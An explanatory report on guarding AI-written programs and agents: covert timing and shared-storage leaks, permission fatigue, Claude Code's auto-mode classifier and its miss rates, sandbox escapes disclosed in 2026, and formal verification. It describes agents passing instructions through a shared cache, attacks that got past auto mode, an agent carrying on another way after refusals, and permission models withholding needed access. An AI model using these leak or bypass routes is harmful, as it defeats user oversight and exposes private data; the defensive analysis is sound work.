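The calculations so far count only the contents of messages, but the timing of requests is also a covert channel. If the component can delay a request to any chosen second within a minute, the delay carries up to log₂ 60, or about 5.9, more bits. An honest program can also leak data through timing by accident, for instance by taking longer when the user has more payments. Researchers usually call this accidental leak a side channel.

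A program can also leak a secret through when it stops producing output. In one example from Bastys and colleagues, a program prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, then enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret number. Every message is public, but the last one reveals the secret. JSFlow accepts this program too. At a million messages a second, counting to a 16-digit number could take over 300 years, but a four-digit PIN would leak almost at once.

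The defence is to make what outsiders see independent of what the program does. The host can send requests at fixed times, always send the same number, pad them to the same length and release results only at the end of a set period. This makes the user wait longer. If an honest program takes between two and ten seconds to prepare a budget, the host has to hold every result until ten seconds have passed. The host doesn't need to delay anything on the user's own screen, because no outsider is watching it.

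### Two programs that share storage

Suppose the trip-budget program can read the bank statement but has no network access, while a weather program has network access but can't read the statement. If the two share a folder, the budget program's charting component can leave the account number there for the weather program to send, and neither program exceeds its own limits. A shared file can carry the whole statement at once, unlike a delay of a few seconds.

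This requires hostile code in both sandboxes. A single author can get it there with one charting component if the model uses that component in both programs.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, describes AI agents that ran in separate sandboxes but shared a package cache, a store of downloaded software components. The agents found that they could leave instructions for one another in the cache, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green warns that email or shared documents could carry instructions between people's personal agents in the same way.

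The host can give each program a separate store and its own copy of any package. If copies take too much space, programs can instead share one read-only cache of vetted packages. The host also has to check for less obvious shared resources, such as free disk space. One program can signal to another by filling and emptying the disk while the other measures how much space is left, unless each has a fixed quota.

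A program's saved files can carry private data from one run to the next. The trip budget has to save the user's change when they move a dinner to another category, so the host can't wipe everything after each run as Carpentier and colleagues do. A hostile component could hide the account number in the saved categories and send it in a later run, if an update has given the program network access. The host could save only each payment's identifier and one of ten category names, which would leave at most 3.3 bits per payment for hidden data. Alternatively, it could label the saved file as private and apply that label to any program that opens it.

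### Processor side channels

Programs on the same computer also share its processor, which keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one program fills part of the cache, it pushes out another program's data, and the other program's next read of that data takes longer. By timing many reads, the other program can learn something about what the first was doing. Some attacks also use traces in the cache to recover data that a program should not be able to read.

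A sandbox's file and network rules don't prevent this, because neither program opens a forbidden file or connection. Proofs about labels may also miss it. Bastys and colleagues warn that a high-level language's model of time has to match the underlying hardware, including its caches. The bounds on location records don't cover it either, because Carpentier and colleagues treat defences against enclave side channels as a separate problem.

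One defence is to give untrusted programs only a coarse clock. A fast read and a slow one typically differ by less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond, so a clock that ticks once a millisecond can't measure the difference directly. Browser makers reduced the precision of the clocks available to web pages in 2018 for this reason. The protection is partial, because a program can repeat a measurement many times or build its own clock by counting in a parallel task. Running programs at different times or on different processor cores further reduces what they share, and clearing the caches between programs also helps.

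### What a home user has reason to fear

For someone running a trip budget on her own laptop, direct routes are the most dangerous, because a component with unrestricted network access can send her data out without disguising it. The malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found used direct routes, though their tests could easily have missed data hidden in the timing of normal requests. Attackers have little reason to hide data that way while simpler methods work.

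Once the host closes the obvious routes, permitted requests and shared storage deserve the most attention. Ordinary code can easily exploit both, and either can leak an account number in seconds. Hiding a number in currency requests works only if the attacker can read them where they arrive. Leaking through shared storage requires a second program that can send data out, and a computer full of small AI-written programs will probably have one.

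Timing is a smaller risk for a program that runs once or twice. An outsider has to observe the timing, random network delays make it harder to read, and a few runs carry only a few bits. The risk is greater for a program that checks the user's mail every minute for a year, because even one bit per check adds up to about 64 kilobytes.

Processor side channels mainly concern companies that run many customers' programs on the same machine, where an attacker can rent space too. On the laptop, an attacker needs hostile code that runs at the same time as the budget program and has a way to send out what it learns. A web page in another tab could meet both conditions, so the user should keep her browser and operating system up to date. A host that downloads the exchange rates every morning and gives each program its own folder would protect her much more.

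## Who decides what a program may do?

Sandboxes, capabilities and labels enforce decisions that somebody has to make. For example, the trip-budget program should send the total to the user's friend only if the user wants her friend to have it, and no analysis of the code or the data can determine whether she does.

The user can decide on each request as the program makes it, or set a rule in advance. The host's developer or the company that runs the platform can set one rule for all users. A language model can approve or refuse each request on the user's behalf. Most real systems combine several of these.

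### One request, four deciders

Suppose the program asks the host to "send this total to your travel companion".

| Who decides | What they know | What they can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user, when the request appears | What she wants, plus the message and address if the host shows them | She may approve without reading, or overlook a wrong address |
| The user, in advance | What she generally wants, but not this message | A rule that allows messages to her friend also allows the whole bank statement |
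| A developer or platform | What the send function can do, but nothing about the friend | The rule may block a message she wants or allow one she doesn't |
| A model | Her instructions, the requested action and perhaps the data | It may take "help us settle up" as permission to send more than the total, or obey a stranger's text |

Only the user knows whether she and her friend still mean to split the costs. But she can't tell from the total whether it is correct, or whether a component used the last digits to encode other information. Her approval is therefore a better safeguard if the host has calculated the total itself.

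### How people answer permission requests

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before changing a file or running most commands. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, someone who reads each one carefully will approve 97. To measure attention, researchers need to know how many requests deserved a refusal and how many of those requests users refused. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But people can reject a plan because it is bad engineering, and a plan is easier to judge than a shell command.

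Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission requests by giving 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative when it published the result. The testers who saw more than 50 requests may also have differed from the others. Even so, motivation would need to have a very large effect to turn 13.6 per cent into reliable protection.

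Smartphone users had the same trouble. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions when the user installed it. Studies of Android, recounted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), found that people paid limited attention to permissions and had limited understanding of them, and that their preferences depended on the context in which an app wanted the data. Research on security warnings also found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation.

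Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and people are probably less careful than they report. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool.

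Almost all the respondents (98 per cent) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. That makes sense for protecting files from damage, but a program with read-only access can still leak private data. People were much stricter when the survey named the data, and 59 per cent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which the trip budget needs.

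The host can also ask the user for permission less often. Anthropic found in its own internal use that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 per cent, because the program could work freely inside the sandbox and the user heard only about attempts to go beyond it. Anthropic doesn't report whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

### Rules the user sets in advance

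Letting people decide in advance what a program may do seems sensible if they judge badly when busy. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day that included email, an airport trip and some purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

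One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model allowed some actions and left the rest to the user. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of these: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | User decides every action | Model decides or asks | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
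| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved reading bank transactions when asked | 12 of 34 | 18 of 44 | 15 of 23 |

The group with rules had the weakest protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without affecting the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control.

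The model had referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so the failures in its group were also actions that people had approved. Those approvals weren't necessarily mistakes. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Nobody's real money or data was at stake, and the difference between the group with rules and the group with the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The study also can't show whether people would have chosen firmer rules if the four categories had been narrower.

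People who write firm rules often make them very broad. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is close to allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

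A rule in ordinary language also has to become something a computer can check. Yan built a model-based system that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, so that a rule against deleting things applies to every tool that deletes. With a "never" rule for each type of action, the system missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4 per cent of those it shouldn't have. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) looks at security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain text. Using a classifier, it estimates that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6 per cent of them, but human checks suggest the true share is well below that. "Never commit secrets", for example, is about what a file contains, while permission rules match commands, file locations and web domains.

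### Rules from the developer or platform

Developers can spend weeks on a rule and have colleagues review it, which users are unlikely to do in the middle of a task. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) presents CSAgent, a system that helps developers write policies for each application before release. A model can draft the policies and developers can review them, so the running system only has to check each action against them. If an action fails the check, CSAgent either asks the user or gives the agent guidance so that it can continue.

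For the trip budget, a developer could supply a send function that accepts only one whole number and an address the user has picked. The program then could not send the bank statement, even if the user or a model later approved it.

However, a developer's rule is the same for every user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that releases passport details only to recognised airlines. It would block a user who wants to use a specialist travel agency, and it would release the details of a user who never wants an agent to share them. A developer can decide what kinds of message are possible, but the user still has to decide whether to send a particular message.

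### Policies and judgements from models

A model can set permissions for each task without asking the user. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) introduces Conseca, in which an isolated model writes a policy for the task from the user's request and some trusted context. The policy limits what the agent may do with each tool and gives a readable reason for each limit. If the user asks the agent to send her friend the trip total, the policy might allow one email to that friend and no deletions. A stranger's email can't change the policy as long as the isolated model never sees the email.

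Somebody has to choose which context to trust. If the policy model can see the user's contacts, it can name the friend's exact address, but an attacker who has added a contact could influence the policy. If it can't see them, it has to write a vaguer rule. The Conseca paper leaves the choice to developers and suggests that users could set rough boundaries. In the tests by Stanley and colleagues, Conseca rarely interrupted the user but let through attacks whose actions looked like a normal part of the task.

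A model that chooses permissions can also be too strict. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two models that select the permissions for a task. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model withheld a necessary permission in 11 per cent of tasks, and a specially trained classifier did so in 21 per cent. Those tasks would fail if the system strictly enforced the models' choices.

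Another approach is to predict what the user would have decided. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied what influences 205 people's permission decisions, as a basis for automating them. Past approvals may mislead such a predictor, though. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a system shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

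Judge models decide whether to allow each action as it comes up. In uncertain cases, a judge can refer the decision to the user, which again depends on the user paying attention. In a stress test, *NEXUS* (2026), an automated checker of agents' plans, blocked 30 of the 71 plans it should have blocked, referred 35 to the user and allowed 6.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is the judge model that Anthropic built into Claude Code. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November.

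Ordinary rules let Claude read files, and edit files inside the project folder, without a check by a model. All other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags the action, it checks again using step-by-step reasoning. If the action is still blocked, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

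The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude wants to take, but not Claude's explanations or the text Claude has read. Claude therefore can't use explanations to influence its decision, and a malicious email can't reach it directly. But the classifier also lacks a record of where information came from. If Claude wants to send the trip total to an address the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the address came from her contacts or a stranger's email.

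In Anthropic's first evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from employees' normal work. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite shared history. A request such as "Help us settle up" could mislead it in the same way.

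Anthropic later tested the classifier on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment, and the classifier blocked 89 per cent. The human testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so adding their review would hardly have helped. According to Willison, Anthropic's Cat Wu had already described the main risks as "far lower than the average human reviewer". But Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and the company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes.

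The rest of Anthropic's evidence is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from those who approve actions manually.

In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic's latest models resisted more than 99.9 per cent of the attacks even with permission checks off, so this test is weak evidence that auto mode itself helps. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a judge model helps. Attacks on it succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 6 per cent with OpenAI's automatic review.

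Independent tests have been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 253 actions in situations that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. According to OwnYourAI's summary, auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped, largely because file edits never reached the classifier. Anthropic lets edits inside the project skip the classifier because programmers can review and undo them with version control, but a folder of bank statements usually has no version history. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) adds that when authorisation is this ambiguous, blocking an action that the test counts as safe may be defensible.

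Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that got past auto mode in most of a small number of attempts. Rehberger was told that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of network traffic. Crosley agrees, but thinks most developers had been relying on auto mode instead.

Michael and Roesner have a different complaint, which is that users can't always tell when a model is deciding. In mid-2026 they examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when its email permission was set to "Needs approval". The only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it, so users couldn't make Claude ask every time.

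### A model's judgement inside a fixed limit

InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* summarises Anthropic's argument for combining two kinds of control. Training, instructions and classifiers make bad behaviour less likely but can't rule it out. Limits on files and network connections determine what is possible when those measures fail. In one case, an employee unknowingly told Claude to send out cloud passwords, so a classifier checking for the user's consent would have found that consent.

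Repetition strengthens the argument. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one would get through is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52 per cent

Real attempts aren't independent, and auto mode stops after repeated blocks partly to prevent repeated attempts from eventually succeeding. A closed network connection, by contrast, blocks every attempt unless the sandbox has a bug.

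The main objection to fixed limits is that they block legitimate work. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxes as safe but demanding, because somebody has to configure each new ability and many tasks need network access. The tasks that failed because they lacked a permission, and those that ELBA's label checks blocked, support this objection. Users who run into too many blocks may also switch the protection off, as many Claude Code users did with permission requests.

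How tight the fixed limits can be depends on how much the task varies. A programming agent may need almost any command, so its fixed limits have to be loose and a classifier has to make many of the decisions. The trip budget is far more predictable. The host can fix the form of the message (one whole number), the recipient (an address the user picked) and the number of messages (one). A model can then decide when the total is ready to send. If it decides wrongly, the user's friend gets the figure too early or gets the wrong one. Without those limits, the same mistake could send the friend the whole statement.

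### Requests that people can answer

Some decisions will always come back to the user, so the wording of the request matters. Suppose her friend is called Mira. The host could ask either of these questions:

```
Allow Trip Budget to use your mail?
[Allow]  [Deny]

Send "Trip total: 2,340 euros" to Mira, at the address in your contacts?
You pressed "Share with Mira" a moment ago. You cannot unsend this.
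[Send once]  [Send whenever I press Share, until 30 April]
[Not now]  [Never send anything based on my bank statement]
```

The user can't sensibly answer the first question, because it leaves out what the program will send and to whom. The second question includes the item, the recipient and the purpose. The host has to write this question, since a hostile program would describe its own purpose as harmless. Here the host takes the purpose from a button press that it detected itself. It also has to send exactly the message it showed the user.

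The warning that she can't unsend the message follows a suggestion by Salerno and colleagues. They found that people care whether they can reverse an action, and they recommend stronger warnings when people can't. For reversible actions, Yan suggests replacing the question with a short countdown during which the user can cancel. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests automated approvers in a system that rolls back any command they block, but no such system can retrieve a sent email.

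The host should remember some answers, or the user will soon stop reading the questions. GAAP's saved permissions removed more than half of its requests. Deciding how widely to apply an answer is difficult. If the user approves sending several totals to Mira, then under Yan's proposal the host would offer the user a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. The user should have to confirm such a rule, because clicking "Send once" ten times may only mean that she was in a hurry. The second request above limits the saved permission to one button in one program and gives it an end date.

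A refusal needs the same care. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a programmer who refused several requests from an agent. The agent then stopped asking and carried on in another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. If the trip-budget user rejects the email to Mira, she may mean "not yet" or that nobody should get the total by any route, including a shared folder. A separate button for each meaning lets her choose. The broader refusal could be enforced with a label on the statement, because blocking one email would leave other routes open.

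The user also needs a way to change or withdraw a permission after granting it. Of the 21 permission systems from research that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly offered one. Commercial products generally did better, but an old session in Anthropic's Cowork kept its access to a folder, and the researchers found no way to remove that access within the app. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58 per cent of respondents wanted a lasting record of what an agent had done. For the trip budget, one page could list each permission beside the messages the program had sent using it, with a button to withdraw the permission.

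## How far can the guardrails themselves be trusted?

The permission to send Mira one number protects the trip-budget user only if the software that enforces it works. The parts that must work correctly for a protection to hold are called its trusted computing base. A flaw in any of them can undo the protection, so security engineers try to keep this base small enough for people to check.

### What each guardrail depends on

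| Guardrail | What must work correctly |
|---|---|
| Process sandbox or container | The host's kernel (tens of millions of lines for Linux, though any one computer loads only a fraction), the sandbox's rules and the network proxy |
| gVisor | The Sentry and the Gofer, with the host's kernel as a second barrier, and the network rules |
| Firecracker virtual machine | The monitor (about 50,000 lines), the host kernel's virtualization and networking code, and the network rules |
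| Full virtual machine with QEMU | The same as for Firecracker, but with a monitor of more than 1.4 million lines |
| JavaScript isolate or WebAssembly module | The language engine or compiler, and every function the host supplies |
| Sandboxed frame | The browser, the content security policy and the code in the outer page that handles messages |
| Capabilities | The language or system that prevents forged references, and each function the host hands out (a few lines for `rate`) |
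| Labels | The labels on the data sources, the tracker, and a check at every point where data can leave |

All of these also depend on the processor and the rest of the host. If the user's laptop already has malware on it, sandboxing the trip budget program won't protect her from it.

A Firecracker machine depends on more than the 50,000 lines of Firecracker's monitor. In October 2026, Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai disclosed a flaw that let code in such a machine take over the host. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, the flaw was in the host kernel's ordinary networking code, which handles the packets that virtual machines send. It was not in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines.

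Linux's developers fixed the flaw that month, but at the end of October SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on updates for their versions. Amazon said its services were not affected. According to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, the hosting company Vercel confirmed that researchers had read some of the host's memory on its production servers, though they took full control only of their own lab machines.

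### Where protection failed in 2026

Most of the other flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026 were at the points where files, messages or network traffic were supposed to cross the sandbox's boundary. They did not involve the kernel, and the sandbox itself held.

Some failures involved trusted programs that acted on files from an untrusted source. Pillar Security found seven such flaws in four coding agents, where software outside the sandbox trusted files that the confined agent had written. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws in their products, but Google left two in its Antigravity tool unpatched because it considered them hard to exploit. Anthropic's Claude Code had a related problem. It acted on a project's settings before the user had said she trusted the project, but it now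 waits for her answer.

Other flaws involved messages between a confined frame and the page around it. In October, the security company Parameter found that ChatGPT's main page accepted messages from a preview frame without properly checking their origin, which put users' private conversations at risk. OpenAI blocked the attack eight days after Parameter reported it, according to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026). Check Point found a separate flaw in how ChatGPT's previews handled pop-up windows, which OpenAI has also patched, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

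A third group involved network filtering:

- The start-up AIR found that Vercel Sandbox's filter could let data reach servers that the operator had not approved. Vercel had no fix yet when Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported the flaw on 13 October.
- BeyondTrust found that Amazon's code interpreter still let some traffic out in a mode described as having no network access. Amazon called this intended behaviour and advised customers who need full isolation to use another mode, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026).
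- Endor Labs found that Docker Sandboxes could release a user's keys to destinations she had not approved if a third-party add-on changed. Docker fixed this on 30 November, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*.

Parameter and AIR both reported no evidence that anyone had used their findings against real users, though AIR could not rule it out.

### What these failures mean for design

Anthropic concludes from its own incidents that the weakest layer is usually the one a company built itself. In its products, gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software held up, but its custom network proxy failed. Many skilled attackers have tested the widely used parts for years, while few people outside a company examine its proxy. A small company building a host for AI-written programs should therefore spend most of its review effort on the code it wrote to connect the standard parts.

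The flaws that Pillar found also suggest that a sandbox's boundary is too narrow if it surrounds only the running program. Suppose the trip-budget program saves its results as a spreadsheet, and a week later the user opens it in an office program that runs outside any sandbox and can read all her files. Even if she has already stopped the trip-budget program, the office program is now part of the trusted computing base, and so is any search tool or backup program that opens the spreadsheet automatically.

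A host can avoid this by accepting results only in a simple form, such as lines that pair a payment with a category. It can check every line, reject any that don't fit the form, and create the spreadsheet itself. When a program has to produce a complicated file, the host can open it in another sandbox.

The same approach works for messages. The frame with the chart only needs to send the outer page one kind of message, saying that the user has moved a payment to another category. The outer page can ignore any message that didn't come from that frame or doesn't have exactly the expected form. But this protects the user only if no other code on the page listens for messages. In ChatGPT, the messages went to MathLive, a component for displaying and typing formulas, which the page's developers had little reason to associate with private conversations. A page that holds bank statements should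 load as few components as possible, even trustworthy ones.

MathLive's developers then changed its default setting, so that it accepts messages only from its own origin unless a site's developer allows others. Sites that install the new version get this protection even if their developers don't know about the problem. Before the change, each site's developer had to add the restriction.

A network filter is harder to get right than a closed connection because it has to recognise every kind of traffic that can carry data, and it can't detect what an approved server does after receiving a request. With exchange rates downloaded daily, the host can close the trip budget's connection instead of filtering it. Amazon's case shows that a setting called "no network access" may still allow some traffic, so the host's developer should test the setting from inside the sandbox.

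The Docker flaw concerns approvals that remain valid after the thing the user approved has changed. If she allows one version of the charting component to receive her daily totals, an update that would receive more data should need a new approval. The host can enforce this by recording the exact version and the data it may receive, then checking both before every run.

### What years of use and bounties can show

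A user can't inspect the trusted computing base, so she has to rely on other evidence, most commonly that many people have used a guardrail for a long time without a known failure. Such a record is some evidence of safety for code that attackers have had good reason to study, but weaker evidence for code that hardly anyone runs.

In 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a flaw in KVM, since patched, that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. Most machines never use the affected code, which runs mainly when one virtual machine is placed inside another. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell, a senior director for cybersecurity at Suzu Labs, credits a $250,000 bounty for the discovery and expects AI-assisted analysis to uncover more old flaws over the following 12 to 18 months.

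A lack of reported flaws means more when a public bounty gives people a reason to look for them. Vercel offered $1,000 to $50,000 per report for breaks in its sandbox, up to $1 million in total, until 1 September 2026. Yibelo found his kernel flaw during this challenge. If nobody had reported a serious flaw, users could reasonably have trusted the sandbox more, but how much more would have depended on the size of the bounties and the number of serious participants. OpenAI paid Parameter $5,000 for the ChatGPT finding, which Willison thought was a bit low for such a serious vulnerability.

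Searching for flaws has also become cheaper. Clubic reports that the pwn.ai team found the kernel flaw in three days, with an automated system that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and less than $700 in model queries. That figure excludes the cost of the researchers' time directing the search and checking its results. Still, ten years without reported flaws before such tools existed are weaker evidence of security than they used to be. Developers can run the same searches on their own code, and a recent thorough search that found nothing would be better evidence than a long period without reported flaws.

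### What a proof about a WebAssembly sandbox covers

Testing and bounties can find flaws in a guardrail but can't show that it has none. A mathematical proof can cover every possible program and input, including attacks nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions are true.

WebAssembly is a good candidate for proof because its main rule is simple. A module refers to its memory by position, counted from the start of its own block. Before the module runs, a compiler turns each position i into a real address, base + i, and has to guarantee that

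0 ≤ i < size of the block

for every read and write. If the compiler omits this protection in one place, a hostile module may be able to read the host's memory through that gap.

Researchers have found two ways to remove the need to trust the compiler. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) presents vWasm, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output stays inside the sandbox whatever module it receives. VeriWasm, which another team published in 2021, instead checks the code an ordinary compiler produces before that code runs. The user then has to trust the checker, which is much smaller than the compiler.

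A module that stays inside its memory can still do harm through the functions the host gives it. WaVe, a 2023 system, addresses part of this problem. Its developers verified that its functions for files and network connections respect the module's memory limits and the host's access rules.

These proofs assume that the processor behaves as the researchers' model describes and that the proof tools work. They cover which memory and resources a module can reach, but not what it can learn from timing or whether the access rules are sensible. If the host supplies a function that sends any text to any address, a verified sandbox will let the charting component call it.

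### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does very little itself and leaves files, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs above it. Its developers proved that its code matches a mathematical specification of what it should do. The original version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, according to *seL4*, the paper that reported the result.

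This property is called functional correctness. In simplified form, it means that

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

so the kernel never does anything that the specification rules out. As Heiser (2026) explains, people can then reason about the kernel by reading only the specification. The proof also excludes whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

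Such a proof takes a great deal of work. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, verified 7,500 lines of its C code with about 200,000 lines of proof, or roughly 27 for each line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and building new tools. At the same rate, Firecracker's monitor would take around 170 person-years, and the proof would not cover the kernel code where Yibelo found his flaw. This estimate is rough, because later projects can reuse tools and methods.

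The original proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. The developers have since removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors by using an automatic tool to check the compiled kernel. The proofs still assume that devices that can write directly to memory don't bypass the kernel. According to seL4's overview of the proofs, not every property has been proved for every platform, so a user has to check which proofs apply to her machine.

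Another seL4 proof concerns confidentiality, meaning that one program can't learn another's secrets through the kernel. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof covers all storage channels inside the kernel but no timing channels, such as those through the processor's cache. The developers have designed defences against timing channels, but in June Sison was still working on obstacles to proving those defences correct (*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, 2026). Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists that proof as work in progress, along with one for a version of seL4 that runs on several processor cores, which almost every laptop has.

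A microkernel like seL4 would have helped against only some of the flaws found in 2026. In a microkernel system, networking code runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel, so a flaw there could still expose the data passing through it but would not automatically give an attacker control of the whole machine. The flaws in files, messages and network filters would have remained, because they were in software that runs above any kernel.

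### What remote attestation shows

The user may also want to keep her data on a rented server, where she can't be sure which software is running. Remote attestation is a way to check. It uses one of the processor's protected memory areas, or enclaves, and works in four steps:

1. As the processor loads code into the enclave, it computes a hash of the code.
2. The user's device sends the enclave a new random number.
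3. The processor signs the hash and the number with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software she expects.

The random number prevents the server from replaying an old answer. If everything matches, the user's device can encrypt her bank statement so that only that enclave can read it.

Attestation shows which code is running but doesn't show that the code is correct. If the host's label checker has a bug, every attested copy has the same bug. The hash is also useful only if a competent reviewer has read the source code and confirmed that it produces that hash. Nobody will do that for a trip-budget program that exists for one evening, but reviewers could do it for the host that runs thousands of such programs.

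Komoroske relies on enclaves for much of his argument that rules attached to data can break the iron triangle. He describes enclaves as protected from everyone, including cloud administrators, and calls attestation "mathematical proof" of exactly which software is running. He also imagines every app being "verifiably trustworthy regardless of who made it". But attestation can verify only an app's identity, so someone still has to establish that the app is trustworthy.

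Attestation also falls short of mathematical proof. Mathematics makes the signature hard to forge without the key, but the key's secrecy depends on the chip. In 2018, *Foreshadow* extracted attestation keys from Intel's enclaves. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist. Intel issued updates, but in October 2025 *TEE.fail* extracted keys from newer Intel systems and secrets from AMD's. That attack required equipment costing less than $1,000 and physical access to the server. Both manufacturers consider physical attacks outside what their enclaves protect against.

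Enclaves can protect the user from an intruder who breaks in over the internet and from an administrator who works only through software. They protect her much less reliably from a dishonest company that runs the rented server, because it has physical access to the machine. This weakens Komoroske's argument for rented servers. This limitation matters less if the host is the user's own laptop, because she already has to trust that machine and the rules on her data don't need an enclave.

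### How much protection layers add

Since any guardrail can fail, Anthropic recommends defences that overlap. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails at the same time as the first:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose each of two layers fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the layers fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If they always fail for the same reason, they fail together once in 100 attempts, and the second layer adds no protection.

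| How two layers are related | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successes in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both must fail, and their failures are independent | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Both must fail, and a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause | About 1 in 925 | About 1,080 |
| Both must fail, and all their failures have a shared cause | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Either failure is enough | About 1 in 50 | 19,900 |

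Even a small shared cause soon accounts for most of the successes. In the second row, it alone causes 1,000 of the 1,080. A third layer with the same weakness would prevent most of the other 80 but almost none of the 1,000, so finding and removing the shared cause would help far more than adding layers.

The last row applies to guardrails that protect against different things. Vercel's bounty rules treated getting past the network filter as a break in its own right, even if the program stayed inside the virtual machine. Once a bank statement is inside the machine, only the filter stops a program there from sending it out, so the virtual machine is not a second layer of protection for that data.

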